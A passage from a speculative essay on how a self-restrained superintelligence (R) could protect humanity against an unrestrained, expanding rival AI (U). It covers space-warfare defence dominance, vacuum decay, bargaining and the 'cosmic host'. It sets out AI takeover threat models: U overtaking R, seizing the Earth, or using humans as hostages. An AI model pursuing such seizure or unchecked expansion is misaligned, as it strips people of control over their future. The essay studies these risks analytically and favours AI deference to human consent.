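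If everyone did stay home, other civilizations might eventually take most of Earth's share of the galaxies, as Finnveden estimates. On Hanson's figures, they would arrive in about 400 million to 4 billion years, roughly twice as long as they would take to meet an expanding R halfway. R, with the resources of one star, would then face a civilization that owned at least 100,000 galaxies. Humans might live well until then, but could continue to do so only if the newcomers chose to leave them alone. If we are alone, that danger doesn't exist, but staying home leaves almost all the available resources unused.

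If R expands at full speed, its border with its neighbours will be hundreds of millions of light-years from the people it protects. On this scale, R would lose almost nothing by reserving the Earth or the solar system, and people could spend a thousand years deciding whether to launch. R's territory would be comparable to its neighbours' when they met, which should help if it has to defend itself.

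About 64% of the space that R claimed would otherwise have gone to other civilizations. If R's people valued a galaxy settled by aliens as much as one of their own, they would gain only from claiming the 36% that would have stayed empty. If they expected the aliens to do harm, keeping the 64% from them would be a further benefit. They would have to decide how to value alien settlement long before they knew anything about the aliens.

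Leaving room for alien life needn't slow R down much. R could claim every system but leave alone those where life exists or might arise. Hanson and colleagues allow for this, noting that new civilizations could arise inside a grabby civilization's territory and would be able to see that they were inside it. How much R would give up depends on how common suitable planets are. In two of Cook's scenarios, only 0.3% and 0.004% of rocky planets are potentially habitable. If R left 1% of each colony's resources unused, its front would slow by less than 0.01%. That would move its border with neighbours a billion light-years away by less than 25,000 light-years.

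R gives up a lot under this policy if it leaves room by skipping whole galaxies. The next civilization to arrive could take them, and it might not spare whatever lived there. R can protect alien life only in places that it reaches first and keeps guarding, so even an AI that wanted no territory for itself might have a reason to expand.

Some of the species that R protected might eventually want to expand too. If R confined them to their home systems, it would deny them the freedom it gives humans. If it let them expand, it could face a new U deep inside its own territory, though one that started with far less than 10% of R's resources. R could reduce the danger by setting aside some nearby stars for each species before it had built a ship.

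## Whether settled territory can be defended

A restrained AI that loses much of the race for space might still keep whatever it has settled. That depends on whether space is defence-dominant, meaning that holding territory takes far fewer resources than capturing it. If R's defences were 100 times as efficient as U's weapons, then by Barten's condition R could hold out with about 1% of their combined resources, and so could survive indefinitely beside a far larger rival. Without such an advantage, any restraint that slowed R's growth could eventually lead to its destruction.

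### A war between two galaxies

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) imagines a civilization defending the Milky Way against another from Andromeda, about 2.5 million light-years away. Each civilization controls its entire galaxy, has reached the limits of technology, and can use the energy of all its stars. The two are about equally strong, and nothing travels faster than light.

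Lasers would be the attacker's most frightening weapon, because the defender would see no light from the attack before the beam hit. Millidge supposes that laser arrays around many stars could deliver 10³⁵ watts to a single target. By Ord's figures, that is about 5% of the starlight of an average galaxy. The beam would lose very little on the way because the space between galaxies is nearly empty.

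Aiming is difficult because the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit after that long, but a habitat with engines can change course. Ignoring gravity, if the habitat changed its speed by one metre per second just after the light seen by the attacker had left it, it would end up about 1,000 times the Earth–Sun distance from where the attacker expected. Searching a disc of that radius with a beam 100 km in radius would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ shots, or 80 million years at a thousand shots a second.

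The attacker could widen the beam instead. Millidge expects a wider beam to warm the habitat only moderately, but this requires the habitat to move further than in the last example. Spread over the whole disc in that example, 10³⁵ watts would still be about 900 times as bright as sunlight on Earth. If the habitat changed its speed by 100 metres per second, the disc would have 10,000 times the area and the beam would be only about a tenth as bright as sunlight. Millidge's defender therefore takes the hydrogen out of its stars and shares it among billions of habitats, which burn it in fusion reactors and change course at random every few thousand years.

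To hit moving habitats, the attacker needs projectiles that can correct their aim as they approach. At 90% of the speed of light, they would destroy almost anything by impact alone. But the defender can see them coming. A projectile that travels at a fraction β of the speed of light, and that the defender spots from d light-years away, arrives

d × (1/β − 1) years

after the light that reveals it. If the defender saw the launch from Andromeda, it would have about 280,000 years to prepare at 90% of light speed and 25,000 years at 99%. It might not see the launch, because the attacker could hide it among its other industry and keep the projectiles cold and dark. If the defender noticed them only 1,000 light-years away, it would have 111 years or 10 years.

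The defender can deflect a projectile instead of destroying it, using lasers to blind its sensors, burn off some of its surface and push it off course. The projectile will then probably fly through empty space forever. Making a projectile travelling at 90% of light speed miss by 100 km requires a sideways push of 25 metres per second if it is a light-hour away, but only 3 millimetres per second if it is a light-year away. The attacker's best reply is to send trillions of projectiles that split up near their targets, dodge at random and arrive together.

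Invasion fleets have the worst prospects. They must carry fuel to slow down on arrival, and their exhaust would shine towards the defender for thousands of years. Sails that brake against thin gas would glow too. Any surviving ships would be millions of years from their own supplies, facing a civilization with all its industry nearby. Millidge thinks invasion makes sense only after long bombardment, when small self-replicating probes might slip through and build weapons from the wreckage.

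An attacker who fired today would wait five million years to see the damage. Millidge concludes that in a war between prepared equals, the attacker would lose more than it could gain. Even a paperclip maximizer would end up with more paperclips by not attacking. Millidge also concludes that most galaxies will stay with whoever settles them first.

### Checking the physics

Millidge warns that he isn't a physicist, and two of his figures are wrong. He suggests that laser apertures thousands of kilometres across could focus on targets a few hundred kilometres wide. But light spreads as it travels, and the smallest spot a laser can make has a radius of

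r = 1.22 × λL / D,

where λ is the wavelength, L the distance and D the width of the aperture. With a wavelength of one micrometre and a distance of 2.5 million light-years (2.4 × 10²² metres), a spot 100 km in radius needs an aperture of 2.9 × 10¹¹ metres, or about 2 AU. An aperture of 5,000 km would make a spot about eight times as wide as the Sun. Millidge's own figure for telescopes fits the formula much better. He calculates that making out a one-kilometre region in Andromeda would take a telescope about 100 AU across, which implies about 1 AU for a region of 100 km.

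He also writes that the beam would vaporize the Earth in 10 microseconds, but dividing his 10³² joules by his 10³⁵ watts gives 1,000 microseconds. Rob Wiblin repeated the mistake as "a few microseconds" when he retold the analysis for 80,000 Hours in 2026.

The longer firing time makes no practical difference. The larger aperture makes attack harder, but probably not impossible, since a Dyson swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun would already be 2 AU across, though its lasers would have to stay aligned to within a fraction of a micrometre. The defender has a much easier task because it fires at short range. To light up a spot 100 metres in radius a light-hour away, it needs an aperture of only 13 km. The corrections therefore strengthen Millidge's case for scattered, moving habitats, but they don't help a planet, because the beam from an array 4.5 million km wide in Andromeda could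 cover the whole Earth.

An anonymous critic makes further objections in *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, some of them mistaken. The critic puts the necessary aperture at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres, which would focus the beam on a spot less than 300 metres in radius. The critic also argues that lasers across a galaxy couldn't coordinate in time, but each star's array could focus its own beam and fire on a schedule the attacker had set long before.

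The critic rightly objects to Millidge's suggestion of sheltering behind a black hole, because its gravity bends passing light inwards and could concentrate the beam on the shelter. The critic also doubts that deflecting projectiles takes little energy, and estimates that pushing a billion-kilogram projectile aside from a light-hour away would take about 10²⁰ joules. Even if that is right, the defender uses roughly a millionth of the attacker's energy, because accelerating the projectile to 90% of light speed takes about 10²⁶ joules. The critic accepts that defence probably wins between galaxies.

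### When the attacker has the advantage

Millidge makes an exception for young or careless civilizations. One still concentrated around its stars could lose most of its industry in a surprise attack, and an aggressor would do best to strike before the civilization spread out. The civilization couldn't wait for a threat before spreading out, because a laser attack would arrive without warning.

His other exception is an attacker that doesn't care how much it loses. A civilization that hated its neighbour could bombard it forever. *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, an interview with Wiblin, gives a less spiteful example. A civilization that cared only about preventing suffering might try to take resources from a neighbour whose way of life caused pain, even if the neighbour believed it was doing good overall. Locusts might or might not care about their losses. Those that wanted to grow as much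 as possible would lose by starting a war that consumed a lot of resources, but those that simply enjoyed using up resources might not mind.

Scattering for safety also slows communication within a mind, and fast, powerful minds need their parts close together. Millidge's defender gives up some energy and some depth of thought to survive. U might not have to, because if it knows that R will never strike first, it can keep its industry in dense, efficient swarms for as long as it leaves R alone. R can still retaliate, so U would have to scatter before attacking, and R might see it doing so.

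Millidge also assumes the two sides are about equal. An attacker with a thousand galaxies might overwhelm a defender with one, even with terrible losses. He also leaves out spying and persuasion. He expects computer security to favour the defender in the long run, but R's people would still be free to listen to U.

### Why distance matters

Millidge thinks defence has only a small advantage between neighbouring stars, or between factions that share a galaxy. A laser aimed from ten light-years away relies on information that is twenty years old when the beam arrives, so the target has had much less time to move than a target in another galaxy would have.

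Sandberg reaches a similar view in the interview. A missile fired at someone on Mars takes months to arrive, so the target can move. In Earth orbit, lasers, missiles and debris are very dangerous because everything is close together and moving fast. He expects the balance to shift more than once as civilizations expand. Fighting across the solar system is hard at first, but better ships would make the whole system easy to reach, and hostile powers could then hardly share it. At the largest scale he expects peace, because the expansion of the universe carries everyone apart.

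Even Earth orbit may favour attackers less than people assume. In *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma* (2020), the US Army officer Brad Townsend argues that believing attackers have the advantage there helps cause arms races, because it leads governments to rule out ways of reassuring one another. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that constellations of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance towards defence. An enemy can easily destroy one large satellite but not thousands of small ones, for the same reason that Millidge's habitats are hard to wipe out.

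R and U begin in the same solar system, where distance protects neither of them, so R has to rely on its nine-to-one lead. It will benefit from a strong defensive advantage only if it survives long enough to spread out.

### How confident we can be

In his talk, Carlsmith said he was surprised by how often people tell him they are confident that space favours the defender. If they are wrong, good civilizations may have to devote a large share of their resources to weapons just to keep up with locusts.

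A reader of the talk replied that defence dominance is about 80% likely, so doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. The reader argued that things in space are far apart and take a lot of resources to reach quickly, so whoever arrives first can protect a place with a small fraction of its resources. As a counterargument, the reader noted that the most efficient structures may be too large to dodge attacks, in which case defenders would have to give up those structures and their efficiency. The 80% is one person's judgement and doesn't come from a model, but Millidge's analysis supports the reasoning behind it, at least for large distances.

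The philosopher Émile Torres, who is more pessimistic, argued in 2018 that people who settled space would evolve into many species with different bodies, religions and politics, which would constantly fear and often fight one another. On this view, it would be better not to settle space.

Milan Ćirković argues in his reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, that defenders of a planetary system would have an overwhelming advantage in supplies, information and the ability to concentrate their forces. He adds that plunder wouldn't be worthwhile, since desperate defenders could destroy whatever the attackers had come for. Attackers could also find undefended stars elsewhere. Even if settlers had claimed 99% of the galaxy's 10¹¹ stars, a billion would still be free. Torres had mentioned weapons that could destroy entire galaxies. Ćirković calculates that pulling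 the Milky Way's stars apart would take at least 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, equivalent to converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns into energy, and probably tens of millions of years.

Ćirković is less convincing about motives. He expects aggression to fade once natural selection no longer shapes minds, because natural selection produced it. But he also argues that an AI that wanted to build spaceships would easily defeat one that wanted to build paperclips, and would leave more successors. That is still natural selection, and it favours expansion. Even without inherited aggression, U could attack R because R had something U wanted.

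Ćirković's best reply is that staying on Earth wouldn't make us safe. If interstellar war were as easy as Torres fears, any hostile civilization could destroy us there. He also objects that if diversity leads to war, a government would have to suppress it on Earth as well as in space. R couldn't do that without giving up its restraint.

### Vacuum decay

If a weapon could destabilize empty space, it would make territory almost irrelevant. Physicists don't know whether the vacuum, the state of empty space, has the lowest energy it could have. If it doesn't, a sufficiently violent event might tip a small region into a lower-energy state. A bubble of the new vacuum would then spread at almost the speed of light, changing the laws of physics and destroying everything it reached with almost no warning.

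Another comment on Carlsmith's talk gives a roughly 40% chance that somebody could trigger vacuum decay, based on reports from well-informed people. Ćirković objects to taking this seriously, because whether our vacuum is stable is still pure speculation. If vacuum decay can be triggered, the commenter says, somebody with few resources might be able to destroy everything unless there were police everywhere. This needn't contradict defence dominance, because a defender might need few resources to stop anyone from seizing its galaxies, yet be unable to stop an attacker from destroying them along with the attacker's own.

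Sandberg calls vacuum decay "only a local problem", since cosmic expansion would keep the bubble from reaching everything. But the affected region could include nearly everything R cares about. A bubble that started near the Earth today could reach about as far as the fastest possible ship. R could protect some of its people only by settling galaxies so far from U that a bubble could never reach them. The danger would shrink as cosmic expansion carried more galaxies out of one another's reach.

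In the meantime, even a tiny risk would add up. If a billion independent colonies each had a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of triggering vacuum decay, the chance that none did so in a thousand years would be only about 37%. R would have to inspect dangerous experiments in every colony, including those that humans ran for themselves. It would also need a way to inspect U, which could otherwise blackmail others by threatening to trigger vacuum decay.

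### Defending the Earth

The best defence is to scatter and keep moving, which eight billion people living on one planet can't do. Even if R could shift the Earth unpredictably along its orbit, Millidge's attacker could cover the whole orbit with about 74,000 shots, each as wide as the Earth. At a thousandth of a second per shot, this would take just over a minute.

The attacker wouldn't need a whole galaxy, because a beam with the output of one star like the Sun could deliver enough energy to boil Earth's oceans in about ten seconds. A shield as massive as the Moon would last only about half an hour, assuming that vaporizing a kilogram of rock absorbs about 10⁷ joules. Millidge thinks shielding a fixed target from prolonged attack by a galaxy might take the mass of whole stars.

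How dangerous an attacker is depends on how close it gets:

| Distance from the Earth | Smallest aperture that can focus a beam on the Earth | Age of the attacker's information when the beam arrives | Longest warning of a projectile at 99% of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 light-hour | 20 cm | 2 hours | 36 seconds |
| 4.2 light-years (the nearest star) | 8 km | 8.4 years | 15 days |
| 100 light-years | 180 km | 200 years | 1 year |
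| 2.5 million light-years (Andromeda) | 4.5 million km | 5 million years | 25,000 years |

At short range, a powerful laser would need a much larger aperture than this to avoid melting itself, but focusing would no longer be a problem.

Aliens are a smaller danger to the Earth than U, at least for now. Any aliens in Andromeda see the Earth as it was before humans built anything, so an attack in response to our civilization couldn't arrive for about five million years. They could have seen forests and reefs much earlier, so Millidge takes our survival as some evidence that no hostile civilization of that size is nearby. This evidence is fairly weak, since nobody would be here to consider the question if one had attacked. If R expands, any aliens at its borders would probably have to aim at the Earth about a billion years in advance, and encounters with other stars and gas clouds would change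 the Sun's path too much for them to hit it.

R's main task is therefore to keep powerful weapons away from the Earth. It has to control or inspect every large solar collector in the solar system, because U could turn one into a weapon without changing its appearance. It also needs to reach nearby stars before U does, because R's rule against striking first would make U hard to remove later. To get a year's warning of a projectile travelling at 99% of light speed, R must detect it while it is still about 100 light-years away. A sphere of that radius contains more than ten thousand stars, and R would need sensors and interceptors throughout it.

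These defences limit how much R can leave to people. It can leave the Earth's land, courts and elections alone, but it can't leave the whole solar system unguarded or let U have the neighbouring stars. Millidge's defender tracks every significant use of matter and energy in its galaxy so that enemy probes can't grow unnoticed, and R would have to watch what people build, including in their colonies, in the same way.

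R could make this less intrusive by inspecting only large installations. If it ignored anything that used less than 10¹⁷ watts (about half the sunlight that reaches the Earth and 5,000 times as much as humanity uses today), almost every community could live without inspection. But a laser just below the limit could hit a city with the energy of 24 million tons of TNT every second. A lower limit would protect people better but leave them less privacy.

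R can also prepare for failure. Wiblin thinks we could almost certainly have backups of our civilization in random orbits around the solar system within a thousand years. R could offer people homes in moving habitats, or store a copy of anybody who agreed. If 1% of people moved, 80 million would have a good chance of surviving an attack that destroyed the Earth. But U could still use the other 99% as hostages, and R couldn't make them leave.

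Well before U had weapons in range, R would have to ask people for permission to guard the solar system and settle the nearest stars. They might refuse, perhaps because they feared R more than U. R could warn them of the danger, but if they still refused, it would have to defend the Earth with whatever they allowed, and their safety would depend much more on U having a reason not to attack.

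## Whether agreements can limit competition

U would have a reason not to attack if it could get more of what it wanted by making an agreement with R and keeping it. An agreement might also stop the two of them from burning galaxies in a race for the rest. Assadi lists coordination of this kind among three conditions, any of which could in principle stop competition from deciding the future:

- A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that almost nobody wants.
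- Independent powers could coordinate closely enough to hold one another to such bans.
- Defence could be so much easier than attack that each power could ignore what the others did.

When farming displaced foraging, none of these conditions held across most of the world. No government ruled both farmers and foragers, people scattered over several continents couldn't make agreements with one another, and the farmers were numerous enough to take the land they wanted. The biologist Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it. Foragers on some remote islands, perhaps including the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, escaped displacement for thousands of years. The sea gave them a strong defensive advantage until ships improved enough for farmers to reach them.

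### A lower bound

Assadi thinks that an evolutionary future, one that competition decides, is unavoidable if all three conditions fail. Its probability is therefore at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

If each condition has an even chance of failing, the result is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Assadi wants to show how confident someone must be to dismiss the danger, not to argue for particular figures. To get the bound below 1% with three equal probabilities, you would have to think each condition at least 78% likely to hold.

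The second and third probabilities are conditional, and the distrust that prevented a world government would probably make treaties harder too. If that raised the chance that coordination fails from 50% to 80%, the bound would rise from 12.5% to 20%. The calculation also assumes that humanity survives and keeps control for long enough to face the problem. A 20% chance of extinction or an AI takeover before then would lower the original 12.5% to 10%.

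The true probability could be much higher than the bound, because a condition can hold without doing any good. A world government might never use its power to limit competition, or it might collapse. Assadi points out that even a million years of world government would be a tiny fraction of the time Earth can still support life.

We can't infer R's chance of losing from any of this. R might win an uncontrolled race because of its lead, and it would lose under a world government that U ran.

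Finnveden points out that the problem returns whenever civilizations from different planets meet, which makes the long run look worse. If R met five civilizations and each meeting carried an independent 12.5% risk, the total risk would be about 49%. That figure is too pessimistic because the risks aren't independent. The physics of defence is the same everywhere, so if R can hold a border against one neighbour, it can probably hold one against another of similar strength. A government or treaty on Earth wouldn't bind aliens, so defence is the only one of the three conditions that R could rely on at each new border without their consent.

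### What two settlers gain by agreeing

Suppose that two equally capable settlers, A and B, are racing for 100 galaxies and want them for some later purpose. Each can save what it claims, or burn 40% of it for faster ships. If both do the same, they claim 50 galaxies each. If only one burns, it claims 90 and the other claims 10. With these invented numbers, they end up with the following unburned galaxies:

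| | B saves | B burns |
|---|---|---|
| **A saves** | A has 50, B has 50 | A has 10, B has 54 |
| **A burns** | A has 54, B has 10 | A has 30, B has 30 |

A gets more by burning, whatever B does. If B saves, A gets 54 instead of 50, and if B burns, A gets 30 instead of 10. The same is true for B, so without an agreement both will burn and finish with 30 each, when they could have had 50 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The settlers don't need to want the same thing to escape it, because one who plans to make paperclips loses as much from the waste as one who plans to make parks.

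R and U aren't equals, so their agreement would look different. Suppose R would claim 90 galaxies and U 10 if both saved, but U could claim 30 by burning. U would then have 18 left and R would have 70. R could win back its 90 by burning too, but would have only 54 left, so it does better to keep saving. Both would gain from a deal in which U stopped burning and received 24 galaxies, leaving R with 76. R would still have 14 fewer than if U had saved without a deal. U would burn for its own benefit even if R refused to bargain, so this isn't quite blackmail. But U would have an incentive to exaggerate how much it could gain by burning.

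Assadi takes two obstacles to agreement from the political scientist James Fearon, who asked why rational states fight wars that destroy part of what they are fighting over. One is that a state may be unable to prove its strength without weakening itself. The United States, for instance, might find it hard to show that its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack without helping an enemy plan one.

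The other obstacle is commitment. Suppose two countries agree that the stronger one has a 60% chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed resources 60:40 and avoid the war, but the stronger country might then use its new resources to demand more. R could face the same problem from a weaker rival. If U is growing faster, it could accept 24 galaxies today and demand more once it had overtaken R. A division of territory is therefore worth little to R unless it also limits what U can do with its later growth.

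People sometimes manage shared resources without a government above them. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved along one spot every day, so everybody got a turn at the best ones. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi explains that the system was easy to enforce because anyone would notice a stranger in their spot. R and U could divide the sky similarly, but R would take longer to notice a violation. If U seized a galaxy ten million light-years from R's nearest base, R would find out ten million years later and would need at least as long again to get there.

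Better technology might make promises easier to trust. Assadi discusses "treaty bots", machines that rivals would build together to enforce their agreements. But one side could hide a flaw in the design. In 2015, entrants in a programming contest wrote innocent-looking software that would secretly cheat in a nuclear inspection, and the winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a weapon. AIs might instead show each other their code, but if they resembled today's neural networks, reading the code might not help much in predicting what they would do. Assadi expects technology to help somewhat, but doesn't think we can be confident that it will aid openness more than deception.

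### Why a locust has no reason to agree

The two settlers gain from an agreement because they want unburned galaxies. A locust that cared only about how far it spread would value burned and unburned galaxies equally. It would claim 50 galaxies if both sides saved and 50 if both burned, so it would gain nothing from the agreement, and it could claim 90 by cheating. If it also cared about speed, the agreement would leave it worse off, because saving makes its ships slower.

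Carlsmith compares cooperating with a locust to cooperating with a program that always defects. People often admire those who stay out of a destructive race, partly because others may follow their example. A locust won't follow it, so anyone who holds back leaves more for the locust.

Real rivals may be only partly like locusts. Suppose that B values a burned galaxy at a fraction s of an unburned one. If both sides burn, B has 30 unburned galaxies and 20 burned ones, worth 30 + 20s. If both save, B has 50 unburned galaxies, so it gains 20 × (1 − s) from an agreement. That gain is 10 if s is 0.5, but only 1 if s is 0.95. With so little to gain, the resources needed for inspections, or a slight suspicion that A was cheating, could be enough to deter B from agreeing.

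R might offer a locust territory if it stops burning. In the race between equals, a locust that accepted 60 galaxies would have more than the 50 it could claim by fighting on, and R would keep 40 instead of 30. This could work with a locust that cared about size and not speed. But the locust would use its extra galaxies to expand further, and would keep its promise only as long as it had to.

### Whether competition rewards cooperation

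The agreements discussed so far restrain competition from outside, but competition may also produce cooperation by itself. Millidge, whose analysis of space warfare supported the defender, makes this case in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), a talk about whether any values we recognise would survive competition among many AIs. A group that works together can beat individuals who fight one another, so selection favours whatever holds groups together. Millidge thinks many human values came from this selection. For example, friendship makes people help one another, and anger makes them punish cheats.

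Millidge also doubts that one ruthless type would replace all the others. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean where conditions are much the same almost everywhere, yet they remain extremely diverse. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, which reduces its advantage. He compares this to politics, where people band together against anyone who is about to take over. If most AIs had decent values and somebody built a paperclip maximizer, the rest would have a strong incentive to unite against it.

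According to Millidge, cooperative values evolve only when the parties have roughly equal power, can gain from one another, meet repeatedly, and remember enough to reward honesty and punish cheating. The settlers' table shows why repeated meetings matter. Suppose A and B play the same game repeatedly, and once either burns, both burn in every later round. If A cheats by burning in the first round, it gains 4 galaxies in that round and loses 20 in each later one. A therefore gains nothing on average by cheating if, after each round, there is at least a one-in-six chance of another.

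The race for space may happen only once. After U has burned or settled a galaxy, R can't compete for it again, and a punishment that takes ten million years to arrive may come after the race is over. Agreements are more likely to last if the settlers claim territory in many small steps, each worth much less than the future cooperation it puts at risk.

Unequal power is a bigger problem. Millidge distinguishes being more powerful than any single rival from being more powerful than all rivals combined. An AI with 30% of resources might be the strongest in the world and still have to fear a coalition of the rest. R, with 90%, doesn't have to fear one, so competition gives it little reason to treat U well. It has even less competitive reason to treat humans well, since they could never threaten it. R treats humans well because of its restraint, and competition wouldn't make it do so if it lost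 that restraint.

In a related objection, one commenter on the talk could easily imagine machines that traded, formed alliances and built reputations, but saw no reason to expect the machines to include humans. The commenter added that corporations already do all this, and that a world containing only corporations would be dead. Another mentioned what humans have done to other species. A third argued that cooperation based on calculation ends as soon as the calculation changes, whereas a real friend cares about you anyway. A fourth wrote that no natural force, including competition, reliably produces goodness. Millidge mostly agreed, and added that cooperation might be a common outcome without involving humans.

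History mostly supports the critics. When powerful groups cooperate, they can become more dangerous to weaker ones. Early farmers must have cooperated a great deal to clear land and defend villages, and this helped them drive out foragers.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi gives a selfish reason why strong parties might spare weak ones. Alaska's private and state wealth is about $1 trillion, and the other 49 American states could change the constitution and take it. Assadi thinks they don't, mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards and the economy would suffer enormously. If AIs owned property under the same laws as humans, they might leave human property alone for fear that their own would be taken next.

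Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a similar proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that under present law humans and AIs are likely to end up in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best move is to destroy or permanently disempower the other. If AIs could own property and make contracts, both sides could profit from a long series of small trades. Assadi notes that their version assumes AIs will want to buy human labour, which a superintelligence might not. His own version assumes only that AIs want to keep what they own.

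Both versions work only if there are several powerful parties. Assadi accepts that his argument fails if a single AI can overpower everyone else, and that it may fail if AIs become so good at coordinating that they no longer need property rights among themselves. He also gives a historical case in which the stronger side probably gained by taking everything. In the 19th century, European colonists killed many of the native people of Tasmania and sent the survivors to a penal colony. The two groups had no common legal system, so the colonists had little reason to think that their own property would be next.

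If an unrestrained superintelligence overtook a self-restraining one and no other strong AI existed, it could seize the Earth without alarming anyone whose trust it needed. The people who depend on the self-restraining AI would be safer in a world with ten strong AIs that traded with one another, provided that those AIs had developed under laws that also protected humans. The self-restraining AI might therefore want more rivals, as long as none of them would consume everything it could reach in order to spread.

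### Norms among advanced civilizations

R might also hope that much older civilizations would protect it. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024), a draft in outline form, suggests that the universe or whatever lies beyond it probably contains a "cosmic host", one or more beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. These might be galactic civilizations, superintelligences, gods, or the operators of a simulation we live in. They may have developed norms, much as countries have developed laws of war. Bostrom argues that we have moral and prudential reasons to build a superintelligence that respects those norms and is a good cosmic citizen.

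R would make a promising citizen. Bostrom thinks the host might prefer newcomers that are cooperative and can be satisfied with limited resources. Human values seem to qualify, because most of us would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. Bostrom also suggests that the norms might let each citizen use part of its resources as it likes. R could use its share to maintain a place where humans run their own affairs, and a neighbour that respected the norms would leave it alone.

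But R would have little say over the norms. Bostrom imagines that civilizations might have votes in proportion to their energy, power or age, and warns newcomers against insisting on the scheme that seems fairest to them. The host might not care about human self-government. In Bostrom's limiting case, an AI aligned with the host shuts itself down if it concludes that the host would prefer it not to exist. R would be abandoning its people if it deferred to that extent, and it would no longer count as restrained if it let the host's wishes override theirs.

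The host might not be able to help R against U, either. Bostrom's case for its existence relies partly on an infinite universe or many universes, and civilizations that far away can't send ships. He suggests that they could still influence an AI here by rewarding or punishing it through things it cares about in their own territory. Each side would have to predict the other's behaviour without exchanging messages. This could work only on an AI that cared about those distant places and believed the predictions. U might not, and a locust that wanted only to spread from where it was would have no reason to care about those places.

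*What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) identifies five assumptions behind the idea. Advanced civilizations must be rational in some sense we understand, some must be able to coordinate over vast distances, and they must have stable preferences about the universe at large. Those preferences must give us a reason to follow them, and a superintelligence must be able to find out what they are. Even if each assumption were 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be only about one in three.

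The same essay distinguishes norms from domination. If a rule holds only because a stronger party can impose it with almost no loss to itself, it isn't a norm, and the weaker party can't count on it for protection. Civilizations of similar strength might develop real norms where their territories meet, but they would struggle to check what was happening deep inside each other's territory. R could perhaps get its neighbours to respect a border, but it couldn't rely on them to notice, millions of years later, that U had attacked the Earth.

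The norms may not be kind, either. The civilizations that dominate at the largest scale will tend to be those that expanded, and if locusts expanded fastest, a newcomer's modesty would only make it easier to push aside. R has good reason to be polite to strangers, since it would lose little by doing so, but it would be unwise to leave a border undefended in the hope that an older civilization might disapprove of an attack.

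### What it would take to keep locusts out

If nobody can bargain with a locust, others can only prevent its creation or stop it from growing strong enough to matter. Carlsmith mentions possible limits on space settlement, reproduction, technology and the build-up of weapons. He finds these frightening and compares them to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy warned that one would overthrow him.

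He worries that people who call for more control usually imagine the best version of it and may get a much worse one. A power strong enough to suppress every dangerous competitor could become totalitarian. It could also become incompetent, like a monopoly that no longer has to please anyone, and stop experiment and growth. Assadi has the same concern about world government, and quotes the economist Bryan Caplan on why a global tyranny might last. With no outside world for comparison, its rulers would never see direct evidence that people could live better. They could also let the economy stagnate without falling behind anybody.

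How much control is worth accepting depends partly on how bad a world of locusts would be. Carlsmith thinks it could be terrible, but not necessarily empty of consciousness. Locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and fight wars, and they would be conscious if consciousness comes with that kind of intelligence. Such a world might resemble nature, which some people admire and others find horrifying. Carlsmith concludes that, despite the risks of control, the best futures probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least where locusts are concerned.

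One member of Carlsmith's audience suggested a narrow agreement that would let people hold any values they like, as long as nobody creates locusts. Carlsmith agreed that the problem becomes easier if only a few kinds of values are dangerous, but said we would first have to check the other ways good values might be at a disadvantage. A narrow ban may also be hard to define. Another audience member pointed out that the first locusts will probably be half-locusts. A company that reinvests all its profits behaves much like a locust for as long as it does so, and most people wouldn't want R to close it down.

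R can be much firmer with U than with humans. It restrains itself so that humans can decide things for themselves, and if it deferred to U too, U could take that freedom from them. R can refuse a bad bargain, insist on inspections, and treat a serious breach of an agreement as an attack, though it still won't strike first. It should also settle the terms early, while it has nine times U's resources and U has a lot to gain from an agreement. A rival that expects to overtake R soon may prefer to wait.

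Humans who want to build a locust are a harder case, because stopping them means overruling a human choice. R could ask people to adopt a ban, and explain honestly what might happen without one. A ban that people had voted for, and that covered only agents built to expand without limit, would take away much less of their freedom than a locust could. But R would still be enforcing it against some people who objected. If the majority rejected any ban, R would have to let the builders go ahead and rely on its lead and its defences to contain what they built.
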